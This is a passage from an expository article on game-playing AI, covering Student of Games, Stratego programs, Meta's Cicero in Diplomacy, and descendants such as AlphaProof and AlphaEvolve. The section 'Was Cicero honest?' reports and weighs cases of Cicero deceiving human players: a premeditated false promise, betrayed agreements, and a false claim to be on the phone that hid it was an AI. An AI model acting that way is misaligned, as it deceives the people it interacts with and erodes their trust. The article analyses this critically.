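| Chess | AlphaZero | 172 Elo points weaker |
| Go | AlphaZero | 1,169 Elo points weaker |
| Two-player hold'em | Slumbot, a strong public program | Won 0.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, the previous best program | Won 55% of games |

The first two rows compare programs that ran equal numbers of simulations per move and were trained with similar computing resources. By the Elo formula, Student of Games would score about 27% against AlphaZero in chess but only about 0.1% in Go. Schmid and colleagues still rate its Go at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional. They call the gap with AlphaZero "the price of SoG's generality" and suspect that AlphaZero's tree search is more efficient than CFR when no information is hidden.

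More general programs were also weaker at poker. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 4.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while Supremus, a program built only for poker, beat Slumbot by 17.6. There was no such loss in Scotland Yard, where Student of Games beat PimBot using 400 simulations per move to PimBot's 10 million.

One algorithm can therefore play both Go and poker well, but it gives up much strength in Go to do so. As with AlphaZero, DeepMind reused the method but trained Student of Games separately for each game. The tests covered only two-player poker, not the six-player game that Pluribus plays.

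### Stratego and other successors

ReBeL and Student of Games both have to list every hand a player might hold. This is manageable in hold'em, which has 1,326 possible two-card hands, but not in Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program cost millions of dollars to develop and did not surpass the best humans.

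Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced the Stratego AI Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, and its training cost only a few thousand dollars. Like Pluribus, it did not adapt during the match. Niemeijer knew this and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

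Ataraxos uses a network trained through self-play to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, rather than listing the possible arrangements. During a game, the program samples these guesses, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts its policy towards the moves that do best. The main difficulty in training was that strategies could keep shifting endlessly, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. The team reduced this with a penalty on extreme policies, which they relaxed as they made the updates smaller.

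Researchers reused the techniques for three other games. The resulting programs beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of Stratego. They also set new records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, and beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. This range extends beyond two-player zero-sum games, though the rules of each game fix who is on whose side.

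Zhang and Sandholm took a different approach in Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see all of the opponent's pieces. A player often has to allow for a million possible positions, and Obscuro searches from a random sample of a few hundred. It scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat the top-ranked human. But it evaluates positions with Stockfish, a specialised chess program, so its search method is more general than the program as a whole.

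The computing requirements have also stayed low. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) spent seven days on four GPUs training a program to play an online strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The team's simulator can run more than 40 million frames per second on one GPU. Ataraxos also depended on a fast simulator, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claims about practical uses to problems for which people can build a fast and accurate one.

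## Cicero: human-level Diplomacy with human partners

Pluribus learned poker without any human games, but in Diplomacy a program that has only played copies of itself can be a useless ally for a person. Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, was the first program to reach human level in the full game, including the negotiations. Its builders did this by training its language, predictions and planning to stay close to how people play.

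### Why self-play fails with allies

Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is a Nash equilibrium. A program that trains against copies of itself will settle on one convention, but nothing in its training shows which one the local drivers use. If it settles on the left, it will always pass its copies safely but will collide with drivers in France, who keep right. More training of this kind won't help, because the program already plays perfectly by its own convention.

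*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* notes that in games involving cooperation, self-play may fail to produce a good partner for humans even with unlimited computing power. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent. It is obvious when programs use language. Earlier researchers trained negotiating programs by self-play, and the programs did well at their task but developed a language that people could not interpret.

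Meta's researchers found the same problem in "no-press" Diplomacy, where players cannot talk. In 2019 another group had trained a network to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it played far better than the best program with handwritten rules. Meta's team then tried self-play from scratch. Their algorithm was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but it did poorly in games with several humans because it had learned a way of playing that didn't fit what human allies expected. Players can still communicate through their moves, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance, but this works only if the neighbour understands the gesture.

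To fix this, the team kept self-play but penalised the program for straying from human play. A program trained this way, Diplodocus, reached expert level in no-press Diplomacy in 2022. Cicero combines the same idea with a language model.

### A language model steered by planned moves

Cicero produces each message in four steps:

1. From the board and the conversations so far, it predicts what orders the other players will give.
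2. It chooses its own orders, and picks orders that it would like the recipient of the message to give.
3. A language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
4. Filters reject the message if it looks wrong or unwise.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the orders it computed last.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. It had already been trained on internet text when Meta's team trained it further on 12.9 million messages between players from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, the recent moves and the sender's rating. During play, the team set the rating to the top band so that the model would imitate the better players.

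Training a model only to imitate messages does not make its messages serve a plan. The team therefore gave the model another input, called an intent, which consists of the orders that the sender and the recipient would most likely give if neither of them said anything more. In one position where Cicero was playing England, it asked France for support when the intent was to land an army in Belgium with French help, and offered support when the intent was to help France into Belgium.

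The human messages in the training data came without intents, so the team had to infer them. They couldn't rely on the orders players gave, because players lie and change their minds. Instead, they trained a second model to infer orders from a conversation, after removing the 5% of turns that most likely involved a lie. They found these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message, they cut off the conversation at that point and added invented lines in which both players confirmed their orders. People marked the correct orders for 194 test messages, and the inferred orders included these 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

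Starting with a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages accounted for half of that improvement, raising the figure from 77% to 87%. Practice at writing messages made the model better at inferring orders, which is a small case of skill transfer, though between two tasks in the same game.

Two expert players then judged messages in 126 situations:

| Input to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
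|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The experts were co-authors of the paper. They knew that a machine had written every message but not which version of the model had.

### Predicting what people will do

Cicero's planner needs to predict what six other players will do. The obvious predictor, a network trained to imitate human orders given the board and the conversation, is easy to fool. In one position, such a network predicted with 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. The team then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The network now gave Belgium a probability of 85%. Human players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network treated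 the message as a sign of one, and an opponent could have used this to steer Cicero's army.

Cicero instead uses an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. In symbols, a player chooses the policy *π* that maximises

*U*(*π*) = Σ *π*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log( *π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*) )

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the player, and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that the imitation network gives it. The first sum is the player's average result. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *π* equals *τ* and grows as the two move apart. The number *λ* sets how heavily the formula penalises unusual play. The best policy has a simple form:

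*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × exp( *Q*(*a*) / *λ* )

Suppose the imitation network gives one action a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation probability *τ* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value *Q* | 0 | 1 |
| Weight at *λ* = 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 |
| Probability at *λ* = 1 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
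| Weight at *λ* = 0.1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 22,026 = 4,405 |
| Probability at *λ* = 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With *λ* = 1, the player usually still takes the customary action, but with *λ* = 0.1 it almost always takes the better one. Each time an action's advantage grows by *λ*, the odds of choosing it rise by a factor of about 2.7. If *λ* is very large, piKL imitates people, and as *λ* approaches zero it ignores them and picks whatever scores best. In the Belgium example, a false thank-you can't easily move the army, because the planner also considers whether the convoy would be good for England.

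The value of an action depends on what the other players do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round it applies the formula to every player, using the average of the other players' policies so far, and then adds the results to the averages. The averages converge on an equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes players for departing from human habits.

People also differ in how much they follow custom, so in each round Cicero drew *λ* at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, then scaled it to suit the position. The values *Q* were shares of the final score, with all seven players' shares adding up to 1.

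Private conversations complicate the prediction. If Cicero, playing Italy, agrees with Austria to move into Venice, France doesn't know and can't react. Cicero therefore predicts each opponent's moves separately, using only its own conversation with that player. When it combines the six predictions, it accounts for the possibility that other players may be coordinating in conversations it doesn't have access to.

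Finally, Cicero chooses the orders with the highest expected score plus 0.003 × log *τ*(*a*), a small term that favors orders that fit human habits and what Cicero has said. If people would choose one set of orders a tenth as often as another, Cicero still picks the rarer set when its expected score is higher by more than about 0.7 percentage points of the total score. Cicero therefore predicts that other people will play conventionally but can depart further from convention itself.

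In one position, Cicero, playing France, had proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero planned to withdraw its fleet and start moving its armies away from the coast. When England refused angrily, it planned to attack. When England agreed only if Cicero moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero planned to withdraw the fleet but leave the armies in place, because moving them would have left it exposed.

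The values came from self-play, with the same penalty for departing from human play. Self-play used no language, because simulating conversations over millions of practice turns would have taken too much computation. Instead, the team kept the program's play close to that of a network that had learned to predict the orders of all seven players together. Two people who make a private deal give orders that fit together, and the network had learned these patterns without seeing the messages.

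### Catching bad messages

Even with this guidance, the language model often wrote nonsense. The team trained 16 classifiers to distinguish real human messages from altered ones, which might have the wrong place name, an incorrect count of armies or a missing "not". During the league games, these classifiers rejected 53% of the model's messages.

Another filter screened for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. In tests it caught 65% of them but also rejected 24% of the others. A third filter estimated how each message would affect the recipient's orders, mainly to stop Cicero from announcing an attack to its victim. When eight candidate messages differed enough in their estimated effects, it discarded the worst three. When experts had a preference between a kept message and a rejected one, they chose the kept one 62% of the time.

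Some mistakes got through. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

### The league test

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. Each negotiation lasted five minutes. Games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held, so a player with ten centres scored four times as much as one with five.

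Cicero's average score was 25.8%. Its six opponents shared the remaining 74.2%, so they averaged 12.4%. A more natural comparison for Cicero's score is 14.3%, the average if all seven players were equally good.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The paper's full list of scores includes 46 such participants, counting Cicero, and three of the humans had higher averages. One of them averaged 35% over 11 games, so Cicero's play is best described as human-level rather than superhuman. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, Cicero came second. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, but this is weaker evidence because the ranking used each participant's best three games, which favours those who play more, and only six participants played at least five.

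Cicero's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and Meta's team informed the opponents after the experiment ended. The team waited because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a person, and because they expected people to treat a known program differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. In the league, one player mentioned in a chat after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody raised the suspicion during a game.

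The short negotiations probably helped Cicero. Meta's team suspects that time pressure made its mistakes less noticeable, since hurried people make similar ones, and expects longer negotiations to be harder. The team also acknowledges that Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's orders, so it could not plan how a conversation would affect a relationship later in the game. Because an intent contains only orders, the planner also had little control over when Cicero asked questions, gave reasons or revealed information strategically.

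The result still came much sooner than Noam Brown, a creator of both Cicero and Pluribus, had expected. *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, reports that in 2019 he thought success would take a decade.

### How much did the talking matter?

The league score doesn't show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Meta's team compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. Talking increased the number of successfully coordinated support moves from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

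The team also ran games without humans. Against six programs that imitated human players, Cicero's average score was 32.0%, or 13.7% when it sent no messages. But messages easily misled the imitators, which had learned that people who send many friendly messages are usually allies. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. Removing the intents and the filters did not lower its score. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference.

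*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of Cicero's language in 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could communicate. In 60 games those three could write freely, in another 60 they could exchange only messages about game actions, and in the last 60 each message was a random one from an old human game.

The starting country affected the results far more than the messages did. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages about actions only, the better of the two meaningful kinds of communication, added 0.2 compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither kind differed significantly from random messages.

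This is good evidence that copies of Cicero gain little from the messages they exchange, but weaker evidence about games with people. The copies all share one planner and one model of how people play, so they may be able to predict each other's moves without discussion. The experiment also compared meaningful messages with random ones rather than with silence. Meta's tests suggest that ignoring conversation hurts performance somewhat. A version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor considered them averaged 10.5% against six ordinary copies, below the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player.

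### Twenty-four games with people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four paid human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Each negotiation lasted ten minutes, and the human players knew from the start that a program was taking part. Before each negotiation, they entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked which of their own messages were lies, which incoming messages they believed were lies, and which opponents they thought were Cicero.

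Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but this overstates its advantage because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have been expected to win about 14 games (24 × 99/168), and its chance of winning 20 or more would have been about 1%. The result therefore still favours Cicero. Per seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and humans won at most 6%.

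Cicero also finished with more supply centres than humans in all seven countries:

| Country | Cicero's average at the end | Humans' average at the end | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Playing stronger countries therefore can't explain Cicero's success. Humans played France, the strongest country, more often than any other. Some of the averages are unreliable, because few humans played each country and only five played England.

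The researchers conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, if not perfectly, once they know it may be present. They measured this with an F-score, which reaches 1 if a player finds every copy of Cicero and accuses no humans. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The final score may be less impressive than it looks, because roughly two thirds of a human player's opponents were copies of Cicero. A player who labelled every opponent as Cicero would find every copy and be right about two thirds of the time, for a score of about 0.8. Only 12 of 42 survey responses came from players who agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

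Two further measurements compare what players said with what they did. A broken commitment is a message promising a move that the sender then doesn't make. A player is persuaded when their final orders include a move that they hadn't originally planned and that another player suggested.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Suggestions that persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
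| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Humans persuaded other humans about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero may have argued less well, but the players also trusted it less. They believed 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of humans' messages. If the broken-commitment figures are right, this suspicion was mostly misplaced, since Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as humans did with each other.

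Those figures are rough, however, because a program extracted the promises from the text. An expert who checked a sample found that only 20 of the 39 broken commitments it had flagged were real, and that it had missed eight others. With error rates like these, the difference between 0.76% and 1.5% is only suggestive. The persuasion detector was more accurate, and 81% of what it flagged was correct.

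Humans also admitted lying to Cicero more often than to each other. The paper gives rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are shares of all the messages the humans wrote, and they wrote far more to Cicero. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%.

In these games Cicero played better than its human opponents but persuaded them less often than they persuaded each other. This result and the 180 games without humans suggest that its strength lies mainly in planning.

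### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's team wrote that it had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests on the fact that each message depends on the orders Cicero plans to give at that moment, and that the training labels came from turns in which players had apparently told the truth. In this sense, a message is honest if it matches the sender's current plan. Cicero can still change its plan after sending a message. It can also keep quiet about an attack, and one of its filters made this more likely.

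Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition concerns behaviour and its effects, so it applies whether or not a program has beliefs or intentions. They searched the game transcripts and found three kinds of deception.

The most serious example is what Park and colleagues call premeditated deception. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its plans after making the promise, because it had already planned the attack.

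The second kind is betrayal. Playing France again, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

The third is a plain falsehood. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

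The girlfriend message is false, but it is poor evidence of strategic deception. Cicero's planner deals only with game orders, so the excuse must have come from the language model, which had learned from millions of messages written by people. The team knew that the model made up details about its personal life and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent this. Even so, the message misled someone about whether they were talking to a person, in an experiment designed to depend on players not knowing that one of them was an AI.

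Replanning can explain the betrayals. Cicero makes a promise that fits its plan, then computes a better plan and follows that instead. This satisfies Meta's standard of honesty, but Park and colleagues also require an honest player to keep its commitments. Cicero fails that standard, which is fair to apply because a member of Meta's team had said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

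The promise to England is harder for Meta to explain, though Cicero's design suggests it may not have been a deliberate trick. The planner worked out intents for the current turn, while those for later turns came from a model that imitated humans, who often deceive in Diplomacy. A conditional promise about a future invasion is also hard to express as a list of orders. During league games, separate machines ran Cicero's conversations with different players, which made contradictions between them more likely. So Cicero may have been imitating what people say in that position, without planning to lull England. The transcript doesn't show whether it planned to, but the difference wouldn't matter under Park and colleagues' definition, because England received a false assurance and Cicero went on to win by a wide margin.

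Their definition is broad enough to also cover Pluribus's bluffs, although bluffing is an accepted part of poker, as deception is of Diplomacy. But Meta had claimed that Cicero succeeded without relying on deception, so it was fair to check the transcripts.

The examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. By the best available count, 0.76% of its messages to humans contained a commitment it broke, which is lower than the human rate. The detector used for this count compares specific promised moves with the orders that follow, so it misses false offers of friendship. Cicero was probably more honest than most Diplomacy players about its next move. But "largely honest" is too generous a description of everything it said, and "expert liar" implies a skill at deception that nobody has measured.

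Later writers have tended to repeat the harsher verdict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states as fact that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception, citing Park and colleagues. By contrast, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model taken from Cicero to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### A hybrid built for one game

Three days after Cicero's announcement, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis assessed it in an article that Communications of the ACM republished. They called it "in many ways a marvel" and thought that no earlier AI system had integrated language and action so deeply. They were most interested in how much of it people had designed by hand. Cicero has many specialised modules, while AlphaZero has one network and one search. Some of Cicero's training data came from experts who labelled thousands of messages, and some came from programs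 written to produce particular kinds of mistake. Cicero also represents orders as explicit symbols, as an older tradition of AI did.

Marcus and Davis took this as evidence against the view that progress comes mainly from making a single model bigger. They suggested that machine learning may be more valuable inside a highly structured system. This fits Marcus's earlier argument that AlphaZero owed its success partly to what people had built in. But Cicero shows only that a hybrid design was sufficient in 2022, not that it was necessary, and researchers have since tried general-purpose language models at Diplomacy. The hybrid also relied on a language model that had learned general English from the internet rather than having it built in by hand.

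Marcus and Davis's doubts about Cicero's generality are more convincing. Cicero had played only blitz Diplomacy. A human player could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with armies that travel by air, but they guessed that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch. Retraining it would also be harder than retraining AlphaZero. To move AlphaZero to a 20-by-20 Go board, engineers would mostly just run self-play again. For a new version of Diplomacy, they would first have to wait for people to play enough games for Cicero to imitate. The original collection had 125,261 games, including those without dialogue.

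The trained system therefore has little breadth, even though it converses in English. Marcus and Davis thought that the style of work might carry over to negotiating a work schedule or planning a wedding, but that few of the specifics would. The planning algorithm, piKL, may be an exception. Meta's researchers found that, with a suitable *λ*, it predicts the moves of strong human players better than imitation alone in chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi, as well as in Diplomacy. Only the method carries over, because each new game needs its own imitation network and value function, and it works only where there are human games to learn from.

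## Where the methods worked outside games

In March 2026, ten years after the match in Seoul, Hassabis credited AlphaGo's methods with advances in science and mathematics. His list includes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which proves theorems; AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs; and the Deep Think mode of Google's language model Gemini. But AlphaGo combined a network that guides a tree search, training on the program's own attempts, and a verifiable reward, and DeepMind's later programs differ in how much of this method they use.

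| Program | Network guides a tree search | Trains on its own attempts | How a computer checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Yes | Yes | Exact arithmetic |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Yes | Yes | Runs the code |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Yes | Yes | Proof checker |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | No | No, but it keeps its best programs | Scoring program written by the user |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | No | Slightly | Comparison with measured structures |

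Hassabis left out AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, although they are closer to AlphaGo than most of the programs he named.

### AlphaProof: a theorem as a game

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean displays the goals that still need a proof. AlphaProof picks a tactic, a command such as "use induction" or "simplify", and Lean either rejects it or works out the new goals. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. The goals correspond to the board position in a game, and the tactics to the moves.

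A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from on each turn, but a tactic can be almost any line of text. AlphaProof's network is a language model that proposes some tactics for each goal and estimates how hard the goal is. A search like AlphaZero's uses both outputs.

The search needed one change to handle proof steps that split a goal into several. For example, the program can use induction to show that if *n* ≤ *m*, then *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* for every whole number *k* from zero up. Induction replaces this goal with two, the case *k* = 0 and the step from *k* to *k* + 1, and the program has to prove both. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of reading notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part. Each tactic subtracts one point. If one goal needs two more tactics and the other needs seven, the split is worth −7, and choosing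 induction, which is itself a tactic, is worth −8. This is the minimax rule used in chess, applied as if an opponent chose which case the program had to prove.

Self-play gives a Go program endless practice positions, but a theorem prover needs theorems to practise on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes training a version of Gemini to translate about one million mathematics problems from English into Lean. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, about 80 for each original problem. Even if many translations were wrong, the training could still work, because Lean checks each proof against the formal statement, regardless of the original English. AlphaProof also tries to disprove each statement, so it can learn from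 false ones.

AlphaProof's network trained on every proof that passed the checker, which helped it with harder problems. This is self-play only in a loose sense, since there is no opponent. The network also learned from human-written proofs before it began to practise, which makes it more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero in that respect.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of that year's problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of the three was the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's 21 points alone would have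 been one short of silver.

The conditions differed from those of the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems required finding an answer before proving it, for instance "find all pairs of numbers such that...". According to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an online forum thread, an ordinary version of Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers for these problems. AlphaProof then had to find which one it could prove.

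Students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but other problems took up to three days. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it spent part of that time generating variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on the ones it managed to prove until it could solve the original. AlphaGo's weights, by contrast, stayed fixed during its match with Lee Sedol.

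Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the solutions, called one of AlphaProof's constructions very impressive and beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* says that AlphaProof solved its one very hard problem by brute force. Both can be true, since a long search can turn up a surprising construction. Because Lean checked the proofs, they are correct however AlphaProof found them.

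AlphaProof is also broader than AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each game. AlphaProof used a single trained network to prove theorems in both algebra and number theory. But it could work only on statements that someone had translated into Lean, and its failures in combinatorics show that its coverage of mathematics was uneven.

### Is AlphaZero's search still needed?

Formal proving moved quickly after the contest. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates by April 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's successor system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine of them, at a cost of a few hundred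 dollars each. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cautions that the solutions had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That is less of a worry for their correctness, because Lean checked the proofs, but Lean doesn't measure how interesting they are.

In Nexus, the original AlphaProof is only one of several tools. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the system keeps a collection of incomplete proofs, which language models revise after reading Lean's error messages. The models can pass an unproved step to AlphaProof's tree search.

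An even simpler method may be enough. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used a loop in which a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's errors, tries again, and summarises its progress when the record gets too long. They tested it on 100 research conjectures with known solutions, of which AlphaProof had proved 50. A cheap open-weight model in the loop matched AlphaProof's total for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem, and a stronger model proved 78.

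The models in this comparison are newer than AlphaProof, so better language models may explain much of the difference. A fairer test used five open Erdős problems and gave the loop the same language model as Nexus. At the same cost, the loop did better than the full system. Five problems is a small test, but the result suggests that formal proving now depends less on AlphaZero's tree search than on a good model and Lean's exact feedback.

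### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. Multiplying two complex numbers allows a similar saving on a smaller scale. Computing (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) directly as (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i* takes four multiplications. Three are enough, because *ad* + *bc* equals (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*, and *ac* and *bd* have already been computed. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick for matrices. Used twice, it multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

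*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes AlphaTensor as an improved AlphaZero. Its board is a tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products the answer requires. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication. The game ends when every number in the grid is zero, and the program gets a higher reward for finishing in fewer moves. Adding the moves back together checks the answer exactly.

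AlphaTensor's best-known result, published in October 2022, is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Its method for 5-by-5 matrices in the same arithmetic used 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced that to 95 with a different approach.

AlphaDev applied the same approach to sorting. Its moves added instructions to a short piece of machine code, and its reward depended on whether the code sorted correctly and how efficient it was. In 2023 it found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines. Less than two months later, the programmer Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both found real improvements, but people using other methods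 soon improved on their results.

AlphaEvolve has much less in common with AlphaGo. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model rewrites the better programs in a collection, a scoring program supplied by the user rates the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round. AlphaEvolve has no game tree or value network, and the language model itself doesn't learn from the results. Hassabis compares its search through computer code to AlphaGo's search for the best move, but many older optimisation methods also generate candidates and keep the best.

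AlphaEvolve's main mathematical result was a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Hassabis calls this its "Move 37 moment". Other mathematicians soon found a 48-multiplication method that does not need complex numbers.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought that an expert in the right area could have matched any one of these results with a few months' work. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it covered so many areas at once. The open-source program *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the approach does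 not depend on anything only DeepMind has.

### Why AlphaFold 2 is a weaker case

AlphaFold 2 uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape the protein folds into. It is the most celebrated program on Hassabis's list and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it is the weakest evidence for his claim about methods.

AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from examples. Biologists had measured roughly 150,000 protein structures over three or four decades (Hassabis and Manyika, interview in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, 2026), and the network learned to predict these structures from the protein sequences, much as AlphaGo's first network learned to predict human moves. It also trained on some of its own more confident predictions, but this was not really self-play, because nothing independent checked whether those predictions were correct.

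Hassabis connects AlphaGo and AlphaFold by arguing that both faced an enormous space of possibilities. He estimates that an average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far more than the number of Go positions, and says that both programs learned which small part of the space was worth considering. That describes the problems fairly, but AlphaGo looked ahead to compare many candidate moves, whereas AlphaFold's network works its way to a structure without searching a tree of alternatives.

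AlphaGo probably helped AlphaFold more by giving DeepMind confidence and an experienced team than by supplying algorithms. Hassabis recalls that winning in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems. Confidence and experience can matter a great deal to a project, but they are not evidence that a game-playing method works on proteins.

### From poker to language models that think longer

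Language models that reason at length before answering may also descend from search. Noam Brown, who helped create Pluribus and Cicero, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, its first model of this kind. In a 2024 TED AI talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

This figure comes from a talk. The Pluribus paper has its own factor of 100,000, but that measures the saving from stopping a search early. In Go, published results show that AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 2,100 points lower when its network chose moves without search. The benefit of search varies by game, though, and MuZero gained little from it in Atari.

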